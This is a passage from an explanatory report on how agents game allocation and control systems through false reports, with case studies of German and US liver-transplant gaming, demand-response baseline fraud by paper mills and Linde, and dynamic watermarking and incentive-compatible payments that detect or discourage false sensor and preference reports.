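In the other six cases, which involved false dialysis reports, the decisive issue was intent. When the surgeon lied to move his patients up the list, he had to have accepted the possible death of an overtaken patient who would almost certainly have lived longer with that liver. He knew that about 400 to 500 patients on the waiting list were dying without a timely offer. He also knew that patients near the top would receive further offers, and the trial court accepted that he had trusted in this. The court found that he could not have foreseen how the false report would affect patients lower on the list. It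 found no evidence of improper payments, or that he had acted mainly to increase his transplant numbers or reputation.

Experts also told the trial court that, without any dishonesty, differences between laboratories in measuring the INR changed the score by three to five points on average and by as much as 12 in some cases. The largest differences exceeded the 11.5 points added by an invented dialysis session. The BGH suggested that such distortions might weaken the case for enforcing the ranking through criminal law, but left the question open.

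### Replacing intensive-care status with blood values

The United States had adopted MELD partly because centres were gaming the previous system. Before 1 March 2002, patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all others, however sick each patient was. Centres could therefore move a patient up the list by admitting them to intensive care. Newspaper reports on the University of Illinois described supposed intensive-care patients who spent weekends at home, and one who was at a restaurant when a liver became available. The programme eventually paid a $2 million fine.

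In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, Snyder (2010) used the switch to MELD to test how widespread the practice had been, comparing 5,221 transplants in the year before the switch with 5,368 in the year after. Nationally, the share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%. Recipients as a group were not getting healthier, since their average MELD score at transplant rose from 18.3 to 20.0.

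Snyder then compared areas that had one transplant centre with areas that had several. Centres within an area had first claim on the livers donated there, so a centre with local rivals had more to gain from moving its patients up the waiting list. A change in medical practice that affected all hospitals equally would have reduced intensive-care use similarly in both kinds of area.

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
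|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD of intensive-care recipients, areas with one centre | 29.35 | 30.73 |
| Average MELD of intensive-care recipients, areas with several centres | 26.00 | 31.26 |

The share fell by about 9 percentage points more in areas with several centres. Each additional centre was associated with a further drop of 3.6 points, and the estimate stayed between 3.3 and 4.8 when Snyder added controls for local trends, organ scarcity and other differences. The scores in the table also suggest that competing centres had been admitting healthier patients to intensive care before the reform. This result is less certain because it lost statistical significance in one of the versions with more controls.

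The gaming added the cost of unnecessary intensive care but had little measurable effect on who received livers. If centres had been moving healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, the reform should have raised recipients' average MELD scores most where several centres competed. Snyder found no such pattern. He concluded that each rival centre had used intensive care to move its own sickest patients up the waiting list, so their efforts largely cancelled out.

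Snyder warns that his estimates do not prove that competition caused the gaming, because the number of centres in an area is not random. They do support the narrower claim that removing the reward for intensive-care status reduced its use. They are weaker evidence on whether total gaming fell, because Snyder measured sickness by MELD. Centres had little reason to inflate the blood values behind MELD until the reform made those values determine priority, and any inflation after that would have looked in his data like sicker patients. Snyder considered blood tests much harder to manipulate, and his study contains no evidence that American centres falsified them. But the German surgeon did not need to alter a blood test, because the dialysis rule replaced the measured creatinine with the cap.

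### Audits and their delay

Since August 2012, German auditors have been able to visit any transplant centre unannounced (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2015). There they can compare the reported patient data with the hospital's own dialysis records, which they could not do by checking the allocation list alone. Doctors and others can also report suspicions to an independent confidential office.

These audits are slow. The commissions finished a nationwide round covering transplants up to 2015 only in 2018, according to the Bundesärztekammer's *Bericht 2017/2018 der Überwachungskommission gem. § 11 Abs. 3. S. 4 TPG* (2018). The Bundesärztekammer's *Bericht 2024/2025*, on the year to November 2025, mainly covered transplants from 2019 to 2021. By the time of an audit, the patient who was passed over may have died, and the operator cannot recover the liver. Audits can therefore deter a centre only through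 the chance of detection and the penalty.

### Independent sign-off

Checking patient data before it is reported can prevent the harm. Under the Bundesärztekammer's *Richtlinie gem. § 16 Abs. 1 S. 1 Nrn. 2 und 5*, the guideline in force since July 2026, a conference of three specialists decides whether to list a patient. One comes from the surgical team, one from the medical team, and the third from a discipline not directly involved in the transplant. In an emergency, the first two may decide alone if they cannot reach the third, but the conference must confirm the decision later. All three work in the hospital that would perform the transplant, and the other two can outvote the third.

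The university hospital in Leipzig, one of the four centres in the scandal, went further in November 2012 by having its laboratory check dialysis claims. Doctors order the blood tests and state whether the patient is on dialysis. Laboratory physicians compare this statement with the patient's other results and query anything implausible before the score goes to Eurotransplant. The transplant office then checks the dialysis records.

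Hunold and colleagues reviewed 7,270 scores from the first six years. The laboratory corrected 30 entries that wrongly claimed qualifying dialysis and four that wrongly denied it. Correcting the wrong claims lowered the median score in those cases from 33.0 to 22.5. The larger number of wrong claims does not by itself indicate falsification, because the great majority of patients were not on dialysis. Wrong claims made up roughly 0.4% of the scores for patients without qualifying dialysis, and wrong denials about 0.7% of those for patients with it.

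Hunold and colleagues, several of whom worked at the hospital, found no deliberate misreporting. They could not rule it out, because a doctor who withdraws a false entry when questioned would look the same as one who made a mistake. Whatever the motive, the errors that the laboratory caught could still have moved patients ahead of others. The laboratory's check could also miss some blood-thinning drugs that raise the INR, because laboratory values alone cannot reveal a drug that raises it only slightly.

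### Criminal penalties

At the time of the Göttingen transplants, German transplant law punished breaches of the allocation rules only with fines. In 2013 parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for a doctor to deliberately record or report a patient's condition falsely to gain that patient priority. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the doctor accepted that someone might die. They must still prove that the falsehood was deliberate, which is difficult if the doctor can plausibly blame a mistake on an order form. Enforcement also depends on audits or informants to uncover cases.

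A 2012 parliamentary question to the German government, in the Bundestag's records, cited calls to end bonuses tied to the number of transplants. Ending them would remove a financial motive for falsifying patient data, but a doctor who lies to save a patient would still have a reason to do so.

### Inputs that are harder to falsify

Eurotransplant's lower creatinine cap limits how much a false dialysis entry can raise a patient's score. Comparing points overstates this effect, because the new score runs from 1 to 36. With a sodium of 138.6, the patient in the earlier example would move from 23 to 30. That raises the estimated risk of death within three months from about 37% to about 89% under the guideline's survival formula. The false entry is still worth making, so the guideline also requires a specialist's documented reason for the dialysis. A centre would have to falsify that too, giving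 an auditor more to check.

Other rules remove the benefit of withholding or delaying information. If a patient takes certain blood thinners and the centre has no valid INR from before the treatment, the INR counts as 1.0, the lowest possible value. Patients with a score of 21 or more need new blood test results every week, and the tests must be no more than 48 hours old when entered. If the centre misses the deadline, the score drops to 1.

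These rules do not remove differences in results between honest laboratories. A centre could still gain by choosing a laboratory whose method tends to give higher readings, and an audit would find every value correctly reported. Hunold and colleagues recommend that the rules specify the measurement methods.

Centres also have some discretion outside the ranking. Between October 2008 and October 2011, 1,187 of 3,406 German livers went through an accelerated procedure after centres had declined them. In that procedure, the centre that was offered the liver chose the recipient. Under the current guideline, nearby centres first nominate up to two patients each, and Eurotransplant ranks the nominees by the usual rules. If that fails, the liver can go to whichever centre accepts it first.

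Blood values understate the need for a transplant in some patients, such as those with certain liver cancers. German centres can apply for an assigned score for these patients instead. *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026), from the US transplant network OPTN, shows that many American candidates also have such exception scores. These scores depend on how the centre documents the patient's disease, and Leipzig's laboratory check does not cover them.

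## Inflated baselines in electricity demand response

Auditors in the German transplant cases could compare a reported dialysis session with the hospital's records, but in electricity markets a customer can be paid for a saving that never happened even though every record is accurate. Under a demand response programme, a grid operator or utility pays customers to use less electricity when supply is short or expensive. No meter can record electricity that a customer did not use, so the operator predicts what the customer would have used, called the baseline, and pays for the difference between the baseline and the actual reading. The customer is the agent, and its report is its electricity use on the days that go into the prediction.

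### From earlier use to payment

Most of the baselines discussed here are averages of recent use. Under the HighXofY rule, described in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020), the operator looks at the last Y days before an event, picks the X days with the highest use and averages them. California's grid operator averages the ten most recent days without an event and then adjusts for the customer's use that morning, according to *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019). Combining the two features gives this formula for a particular hour:

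baseline = average use in that hour on the X highest of the last Y days × (use this morning ÷ average morning use on those X days)

Suppose a factory used 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 kWh between 4 and 5 pm on its last five working days, and the operator averages the highest three to get 110 kWh. On the day of the event, hot weather raises the factory's morning use 10% above its level on those three days, so the operator raises the baseline by the same percentage, to 121 kWh. If the factory then uses 100 kWh between 4 and 5 pm, the operator pays for a reduction of 21 kWh.

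Operators usually leave event days out of the average, because a customer who kept responding would otherwise lower its own baseline. They also use baselines to check whether customers delivered the reductions they promised and what those reductions were worth, according to the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) settlement with a paper mill. An inflated baseline therefore costs other customers money and can leave the operator counting on a reduction that will not come.

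### A reduction that never happened

For example, a customer might normally use 100 kWh in a certain hour and pay $0.10 per kWh. The operator sets the baseline at the customer's average use in that hour over ten days and pays $1.50 per kWh for reductions below it. If the customer uses 20 kWh more than it needs in that hour on each of the ten days, it spends an extra $20 and raises its baseline to 120 kWh. During the event, it uses its normal 100 kWh, and the operator pays it $30 for a reduction of 20 kWh. If another event follows the next day, the customer earns another $30 at no extra cost, because the first event day is not included in the average.

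Inflating the baseline is cheaper when the operator averages only high-use days. If the operator uses the highest five of the ten days, and the customer's days are otherwise alike, the customer needs to inflate only five of them. The cost falls to $10 and the payment stays at $30.

The customer really did use 120 kWh in those hours, so an inspector who tests the meter will find nothing wrong. To show that the customer staged this usage, an auditor would have to establish how much the customer would have used without the programme, which a meter cannot measure.

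Baselines can also be wrong when nobody is gaming them. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* gives the example of a customer who happens to be on holiday during an event and earns a payment without any hardship. The meter data look much the same as when a customer inflates the baseline deliberately.

### Two paper mills in Maine

In 2007 ISO New England, the regional grid operator, ran a programme in which customers offered, a day ahead, to buy less electricity from the grid between 7 am and 6 pm. A new participant's baseline was its average use in each hour over its first five business days. The operator then updated the baseline daily, except on days when it had accepted the customer's offer.

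Lincoln Paper and Tissue generated some of its own power and normally bought about 16 MW from the grid during those hours. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), on the five baseline days the company cut its generator's output by 3 MW shortly before 7 am, bought the missing power from the grid, and turned the generator back up at 6 pm. This raised its measured use to about 19 MW and cost about $10,000.

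Lincoln then ran the generator as usual while offering a reduction on almost every working day, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per MWh. Market prices were higher, so ISO New England almost always accepted, and each acceptance kept the inflated baseline in place. ISO New England paid Lincoln $5,015 for the first day and a total of $379,016 by February 2008.

Rumford Paper did the same on a larger scale. Its generator usually supplied almost all of the mill's 95 MW demand, and the company cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 MW while the operator measured the baseline. Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on replacement power and to recover this within a week. It received $2.84 million in just over six months.

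The plan came from an energy consultant, Richard Silkman of Competitive Energy Services. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked whether it was legitimate, and he and his firm said it was. FERC (2013) held Silkman and the firm separately liable. It ordered penalties of $1.25 million for him and $7.5 million for the firm, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013).

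Lincoln contested the charge of fraud. It argued that the rules never defined "normal" use and that its old generator was too unreliable to count as part of normal operations. It also argued that the generator was itself a form of demand response, so turning it down showed the operator what the mill would otherwise have needed from the grid. This last argument had some basis, since the programme admitted customers with their own generators. FERC answered that a customer who would run its generator anyway was not allowed to turn it down just to set a baseline.

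The timing also counted against Lincoln, which had reduced its generator's output only during the measured hours, although its own power was cheaper than the grid's. The electricity meter was accurate, but the match between its readings and the programme's timetable, together with evidence about the generator, revealed the scheme. A company that had also drawn extra grid power outside those hours would have left weaker evidence.

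In February 2008 ISO New England ended the arrangement by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per MWh, so that it would accept fewer offers and update baselines more often. It accepted Lincoln's last offer on 7 February. The higher minimum also shut out honest customers willing to cut their use for less than $121.

FERC had much less success in collecting the penalties. It ordered Lincoln to repay its gains and pay a further $5 million, but Lincoln did not pay, and FERC went to court. The mill filed for bankruptcy in 2015. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) approved a settlement that gave FERC claims for both sums against the company's estate. The $5 million claim ranked behind other debts, and FERC did not know how much it would recover. Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty on top of repayment, but it too was bankrupt, and FERC accepted $3.04 million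 to cover both, $200,000 more than Rumford had gained. Neither company admitted fraud.

### Stadium lights in Baltimore

If a baseline relies on the hours just before an event, a customer can inflate it by using more electricity in those hours, rather than for days. On 24 September 2010, PJM, the grid operator for the Baltimore area, announced an emergency event that would begin in two hours. The lights then came on at the Camden Yards baseball park, although the Baltimore Orioles had no home game, and witnesses in the city reported this to PJM.

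The Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the park, took part in demand response through the company Enerwise. PJM allowed Enerwise to measure a reduction by comparing electricity use during an event with use in the surrounding hours. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) on Enerwise, stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them in 2009 to "turn on everything" they could before events.

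The lights earned the stadium authority no extra money, because PJM refused to use the same-day comparison for the three events of 2010. Under another method, the authority had met its commitment anyway. An operator could automatically compare the results of two methods for every customer, without waiting for witnesses. A large gap would justify investigating but would not prove gaming, since a sudden heatwave can also produce one.

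Enerwise made its improper profit of $20,726 by staging its performance in a different way. It had promised PJM a reduction that depended on running two backup generators together, but they could not reliably do so. For a required test in August 2009, an Enerwise engineer bypassed a sensor so that both would run, then restored the setting afterwards. The generators passed the test, but the stadium authority could not have relied on them in an emergency. Enerwise paid a penalty of $780,000, returned the profit and agreed to invest $500,000 in metering and automatic controls, without admitting a violation.

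### A seven-day spike in Indiana

More than a decade after the Maine cases, the industrial gas company Linde exploited the same practice of excluding event days from the baseline. Its plant in Indiana, which separates air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen, can draw 330 MW. The regional grid operator, MISO, calculated the plant's baseline from days within the previous 45, normally skipping days when it had accepted an offer.

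Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set its baseline for the next 38. It ran the plant hard for about a week without offering reductions, then ran it at a lower level for about six weeks and offered a reduction every day. From 2020 it also operated some equipment solely to raise its electricity use, and released the resulting gases into the air. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde received $48.5 million from the programme between August 2017 and July 2022. The local utility, through which Linde took part, received another $7.7 million. Both returned the money without admitting a violation, and Linde also paid a penalty of $10.5 million.

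FERC's enforcement staff based this case on a breach of MISO's rules and did not allege fraud. Linde made its offers in the morning, learned in the afternoon whether MISO had accepted them, and kept to its production plan either way. The staff therefore only had to show that MISO's acceptance of an offer did not change Linde's plan, and did not need to establish what Linde's "normal" electricity use was.

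### Whether the penalties deter

The table applies the earlier break-even test, gain ÷ (gain + penalty), to the three companies that inflated their baselines for months or years. This version of the test is for agents who must repay their gain as well as pay a penalty. It leaves out what the inflation cost the companies.

| Company | Gain | Penalty | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
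| Lincoln, as ordered | $0.38 million | $5 million | 7% |
| Rumford, as agreed | $2.84 million | $10 million | 22% |
| Rumford, after bankruptcy | $2.84 million | $0.2 million | 93% |
| Linde | $48.5 million | $10.5 million | 82% |

Linde's penalty was the largest of the three, but it was the smallest relative to the gain until bankruptcy reduced Rumford's penalty. A company facing the same terms would expect to profit from inflating its baseline unless it thought it was very likely to be caught. This calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to reputation, so it somewhat overstates the incentive.

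Later cases have mostly involved false claims other than inflated baselines. The only demand response case in FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* concerned Voltus, a company accused of registering customers without their knowledge or consent. An auditor can uncover that by calling the customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring also counts one demand response settlement in 2025, after several in 2024. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million for energy-efficiency savings that FERC found their project had not caused. That case also depended on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, although it involved no inflated baseline.

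Operators have also tightened their tests. In November 2025, FERC accepted stricter testing rules for some customers in MISO's market, according to Troutman Energy Report. Testing can catch a customer that cannot reduce its use at all, but it works less well against one that can prepare for the test, as the Baltimore generators showed.

### Hiding the event dates

Inflating a baseline is less attractive if the customer does not know when an event will come. In the ten-day example, such a customer would have to waste 20 kWh every ordinary day, at a cost of $2 a day, to earn $30 on each event day. This pays only if there are fewer than 15 ordinary days per event. If the event could fall in any of four hours, the customer would have to inflate all four, which pays only if there are fewer than four ordinary days per event.

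This protection depends on the operator choosing the dates. Lincoln, Rumford and Linde largely chose their own event days by making offers that were almost certain to be accepted. PJM chose the emergency dates in Baltimore, but it gave two hours' notice, which left time to switch on the lights. An operator that uses a same-day adjustment should base it on electricity use before the announcement. Even then, customers can use weather forecasts to guess when an event is likely.

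Batteries weaken the protection further. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (2019) notes that manipulation used to require effort or discomfort, whereas a battery can raise a customer's measured use automatically. If the customer stores the extra 20 kWh in a battery that loses 10% of the energy, and uses the rest later that day, the daily cost falls from $2 to $0.20. Ignoring battery wear, inflating the baseline is then profitable with up to 150 ordinary days per event.

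The battery's owner could inflate the baseline without meaning to, because software that schedules charging to minimise the bill could find the strategy by itself. Asking whether the customer meant to deceive would do little to stop such software. The 2019 paper warns that customers might exploit the baseline without being aware of it. Its method plans the battery's use over periods of up to a year, with uncertain event dates, so that programme designers can measure the incentive before they adopt a rule.

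### Declared baselines and random calls

Another option is to let customers state their own baselines and penalise overstatement. In *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017) propose a scheme in which each customer declares its expected use and the value it places on an additional unit of electricity. The company running the programme then calls on customers with a certain probability. It pays those it calls for reductions from their declared baselines, and penalises those it does not call if they use less than they declared. Muthirayan and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

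The chance of a call matters as much as the penalty. Suppose a customer that needs 100 kWh declares 120, and the programme calls it in one event out of five. At the earlier price of $1.50 per kWh, the lie earns an average of $6 per event. When the customer isn't called, it can avoid the penalty by wasting 20 kWh, which costs $2. That averages $1.60 per event, so lying pays. If the customer didn't waste the electricity, a penalty of $0.50 per kWh on the missing 20 kWh would average $8 per event, and lying would lose money.

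At these prices and that rate of calls, no penalty would make honesty the better choice. For a penalty to work, the programme would have to call each customer in fewer than 1 in 16 events, or pay less for reductions. If it paid $0.30 per kWh, it could call each customer in almost 1 in 4 events. Calling each customer less often means enrolling many more customers than each event needs, and a lower payment may not attract enough of them.

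Penalties also fall on customers who are honest but cannot predict their own use. A factory with a steady production schedule can declare a reliable figure, but a household may not know whether anyone will be at home. The household could protect itself by declaring too little, but it would then be paid less when asked to cut its use.

### Comparison groups

An operator can avoid relying on a customer's past usage by comparing customers with similar ones during the same event. Suppose it enrols 1,000 households and leaves out 200 at random when it calls an event. If those 200 use an average of 3.0 kWh in the event hour and the other 800 use 2.4, the average reduction is 0.6 kWh per household, or 480 kWh in all. A household could not have changed this figure by wasting electricity the week before. Random selection matters because households that volunteer for a particular event may already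 plan to be away.

The method measures the group's reduction more reliably than any one household's. If the operator paid each household for the gap between its own use and the 3.0 kWh average, households in small flats would earn money at every event without reducing their use. Correcting for each household's normal use would bring back the incentive to inflate it. The operator can instead pay all participants the same amount, but then each household gains almost nothing by cutting its own use.

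A company can also game a comparison group if it controls equipment in both groups. It could run air conditioners harder in the 200 homes that were left out, which would make the other 800 appear to have saved more. The company should therefore not know which homes are in the comparison group, which is hard to arrange if it sends the instructions to every home.

A paper mill or an air separation plant may have no comparable neighbour, so the operator could instead reject a random share of its offers and compare its electricity use on accepted and rejected days. Linde would have shown no difference, because it kept to the same plan either way. A customer who knew of the comparison could waste electricity on rejected days. The operator would therefore need to reject offers often enough to make that waste expensive, and would lose some genuine reductions by doing so.

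## False state reports in feedback control

An inflated baseline changes what a customer earns, but a false report in feedback control also changes the physical system, because the operator repeatedly measures the system and acts on each measurement. Thermostats and the controllers of chemical plants and self-driving cars work this way. The agent is whoever supplies the measurement, and the operator runs the controller.

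### A room with a false thermometer

The simplest model of a feedback loop is a single equation:

x[t+1] = a × x[t] + b × u[t] + w[t+1]

Here x is the state (such as the temperature of a room), u is the control input (such as heating power), and w is random noise (such as draughts). The share of the current state that carries over to the next step is a, and the effect of one unit of control input is b. An operator can estimate a and b from past data, which makes the equation a simple learned model.

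The controller never sees x. It sees only a reported state, z, and calculates the control input from that. Suppose x is the number of degrees by which a room is above its target, a is 0.9 and b is 0.5. To bring the next state to zero, the controller sets u to −1.8 × z. An occupant who wants a warmer room subtracts 2 degrees from every reading. Leaving out the noise, this happens:

| Step | True state | Reported state | Control input |
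|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.36 |

The room stays 1.8 degrees too warm, but the false reports make it look almost on target to the operator. They also cause a constant prediction error. From the second step on, the model predicts that the next report will be 0, but it is always −0.2. With enough readings, the operator could tell this error from noise.

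A more skilled agent can avoid the error by simulating a room instead of measuring the real one. It puts its last report and the known control rule into the equation, adds random noise of the right size, and reports the result. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, point out that the operator cannot detect this, because the invented noise could have been the real noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the real room's typical error grows to about 1.5 degrees because nobody is controlling it, compared with 0.5 degrees under honest reports.

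Real attackers have used cruder false reports. Satchidanandan and Kumar recount how Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran in 2010, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during each attack.

### A secret signal in the control input

Dynamic watermarking detects when an agent reports the state of a simulated room instead of the real one. At each step, the controller adds a small random number, e, to the control input. The agent may know how the controller draws these numbers, but not their values. The numbers affect the real room, so their effect appears in honest reports but not in simulated ones.

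The controller then runs two tests, in which g is the input from the ordinary control rule and σ² is a variance:

- Test 1: the average of (z[t+1] − a × z[t] − b × g[t] − b × e[t])² should equal σ²(noise).
- Test 2: the average of (z[t+1] − a × z[t] − b × g[t])² should equal b² × σ²(signal) + σ²(noise).

In the first test, the controller subtracts every effect it can calculate, including that of the secret signal, so only noise should remain. In the second, it leaves the signal's effect in, so the remainder should be larger by a known amount. Suppose the noise in the room has a variance of 0.25, and the secret signal has a variance of 1, which adds another 0.25 to the variance of the room's temperature.

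| Reports | Test 1 (should be 0.25) | Test 2 (should be 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 degrees too low every time | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Simulated room with noise of 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Simulated room with noise of 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

An agent that adds noise to its simulation can pass the second test, but it then fails the first by more.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that no other lie can pass both tests in the long run. An agent can work out the combined effect of the signal and the noise from the real temperature, but it cannot separate the two. To pass both tests, the agent must keep its distortion uncorrelated with the signal. Since it cannot tell signal from noise, such a distortion is also uncorrelated with the noise. The distortion can therefore only increase the result of the first test, so the agent passes only if the average square of the distortion is zero.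 For a system that settles down by itself, as the room does when a is below 1, the average squared gap between reported and true states is then also zero.

The proof assumes that the operator knows a, b and the variance of the noise, that the device applying the control input is honest, and that the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve). Satchidanandan and Kumar have a version for other kinds of noise, but it requires the secret signal to be as strong as the noise, which raises the standard deviation of the total disturbance by 41%.

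The signal also disturbs the room, doubling the variance of the temperature in the example from 0.25 to 0.50. A weaker signal, with a variance of 0.04, would raise the temperature variance only to 0.26. But it would also shrink the gap between honest and simulated reports in the second test from 0.25 to 0.01, and the controller would need many more readings to tell them apart.

### Short lies and false alarms

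The theorem concerns averages over unlimited time, so an agent that lies for an hour and is honest ever after has an average distortion of zero, even though an hour may be enough to wreck a centrifuge. Satchidanandan and Kumar suggest applying the tests to a moving window of recent readings and raising an alarm when the result would be too unlikely under honest reporting. A lower alarm threshold catches more lies but produces more false alarms. The controller must keep testing indefinitely, because an agent may report honestly for years before its first lie. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's simulation of an industrial process, the agent began lying at step 4,500, and the test statistic rose steadily from about that point.

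An alarm can occur even when no one has lied. A broken sensor can trigger one, and so can a working sensor in a room where someone has left a window open for days, because the model doesn't include the window. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) shows that such persistent disturbances make dynamic watermarking less accurate. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) adds that the method only detects attacks. After an alarm, the operator still has to run the system without trustworthy readings, and only some plants can switch to manual control.

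In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018) tested watermarking on a Segway robot that followed a path while an attack altered its measurements. They compared watermarking with three older detectors, which check only whether the gaps between predicted and measured states look normal. Watermarking consistently detected attacks that the others could not, and the robot followed its path no worse with the added signal. However, an attacker who stays just below the alarm threshold can push the controller's estimate about as far off under watermarking as under the older detectors.

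Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, refined an existing version of the method for vehicles that turn and change speed, for which a and b vary over time. Researchers had previously tried that version only in simulations of a simplified vehicle. On a one-tenth-scale rover and in a detailed car simulator, the refined version detected replayed measurements quickly in repeated runs. The survey also lists demonstrations on a laboratory process-control system, a transport testbed and a full-size autonomous vehicle. In both of their studies, Porter and colleagues ran attacks they had designed themselves, so the results give little evidence of how well the method would detect an agent that adjusts its lies after each alarm.

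### Payments for honest preferences

An operator can use watermarking to check a reported temperature because the temperature responds to the heating. An occupant's preferences do not respond this way, so the operator cannot send a signal to test a claim that a warmer room is worth a great deal. It can instead choose payments that make exaggeration unprofitable.

The standard method is Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments. Each agent reports what every option is worth to it, and the operator chooses the option with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays a pivot charge equal to the loss its presence causes the others. This is the highest total the others could have had without the agent, minus their total under the chosen option.

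Suppose Ana and Ben share a thermostat and honestly report these values:

| Temperature | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 21 °C | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 22 °C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The operator chooses 21 °C. Without Ana, it would have chosen 20 °C, which is worth 5 to Ben instead of 3, so Ana pays 2 and has a net gain of 2. Without Ben, it would have chosen 22 °C, which is worth 2 more to Ana, so Ben pays 2 and has a net gain of 1.

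If Ana claims that 22 °C is worth 9 to her, she gets it. It is really worth 6 to her, and her charge rises to 5, so her net gain falls to 1. Her net gain always equals her true value for the chosen option plus Ben's reported value for it, minus 5, which she cannot influence. Her gain is therefore highest when the operator picks the option with the highest sum of those two values, which it does when she is honest. This holds whatever Ben reports, so the rule is strategy-proof. When the operator only decides whether to serve an agent, the pivot charge is the same as the critical payment defined earlier.

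The charges may not cover the operator's costs. Ma and Kumar (2019), in *Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, consider an electricity market in which the operator pays suppliers and charges consumers. With quadratic values, the operator pays out more than it takes in. To fix this, they multiply the first part of every charge, the others' best total without the agent, by a constant. In their example with two suppliers and two consumers, any constant between 1.13 and 1.19 avoids a subsidy and still leaves every agent better off for taking part. This works only if no agent has much more or much less market power than the rest. When Ma and Kumar raised one supplier's costs far enough, no constant worked.

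### When today's report changes tomorrow's payoff

VCG payments can fail when an operator applies them one step at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben each need one hour of heating from a boiler that can serve one flat at a time. Heating is worth 10 to Ana in the first hour and 9 in the second, and 8 to Ben in either hour. At the start of each hour, the operator asks for their values and charges whoever gets the heating for the other's loss in that hour alone.

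| Ana's report in hour 1 | First hour | Second hour | Ana's net gain | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true) | Ana, who pays 8 | Ben, who pays nothing | 2 | 18 |
| 7 (false) | Ben, who pays 7 | Ana, who pays nothing | 9 | 17 |

Ana understates her need, so Ben goes first and she then has the boiler to herself. The operator could remove her incentive to misreport by planning both hours at the start. Ben gets 8 from an hour of heating whether or not Ana is there, so she would pay nothing for the whole plan and would earn 10 by reporting honestly. Ma and Kumar prove that VCG payments keep agents honest over any number of steps if nothing random happens and the operator fixes the whole plan in advance.

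With random noise, agents learn new private facts at every step, so the operator has to keep asking for reports. It could charge each agent for the loss it is expected to cause the others over all remaining steps, calculated from the latest reports. Ma and Kumar find that under this rule, honesty is Ana's best choice only if Ben is honest too. If Ben lies about his flat's temperature at 6 pm and reports the truth at 7 pm, the operator's 6 pm forecast is wrong, and so is the charge based on it. Ana might do better by adjusting her own report to the lie she expects from Ben. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by being the only one to change its behaviour, but the rule is not strategy-proof.

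### Layered payments

Ma and Kumar found a solution for one class of systems, which they first presented in *The Strategic LQG System* (2018). The agents' systems must follow linear equations like the room's, with Gaussian noise. Their costs must also be quadratic, so that an error twice as large costs four times as much. At each step:

1. Each agent reports only the latest shock to its system, w, instead of its whole state.
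2. The operator works out the best response to the new shocks over all remaining steps, as if no more shocks were coming, and adds this to its plans for earlier shocks.
3. It charges each agent for the effect of this new layer of the plan on the others.

Suppose the best plan halves any temperature error every hour. A flat loses 2 degrees in the first hour and gains 1 in the second.

| Hour | Left from the first shock | Left from the second shock | Temperature error |
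|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The layers add up to the true state because the best control input in these systems is a fixed multiple of the error. The layers' costs can't be calculated separately and then added, because the second shock cancels what is left of the first and lowers the flat's cost. The operator therefore has to count each layer's effect on top of the earlier ones.

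An agent that reports a false shock changes the current layer and pays for that layer immediately. Future shocks average zero whatever the agent reports now, so on average its report does not change later layers or charges. Ma and Kumar work backwards from the last step to prove that reporting the true shock is each agent's single best strategy at every step.

They also simulated a market with two generators and two consumers, in which one generator either reported its shock truthfully or always misreported it by 0.1.

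| Generator's report | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 too low | 25.4 |
| True | 27.8 |
| 0.1 too high | 25.2 |

The simulation agrees with the theorem but adds little to it, since only one agent lied, and only in two simple ways.

The guarantee depends on agents being rational, meaning that they report honestly whenever honesty is their single best strategy and expect everyone to do the same later. It is slightly weaker than ordinary strategy-proofness because the proof at each step assumes honest reports at all later steps. If the noise isn't Gaussian, honesty is still the agents' best strategy, but the operator's plan is only the best among linear control rules. For nonlinear systems or non-quadratic costs, Ma and Kumar conjecture that no payment rule can both make honesty the best strategy regardless of what others do and achieve the best total outcome.

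### Heating and cooling an apartment building

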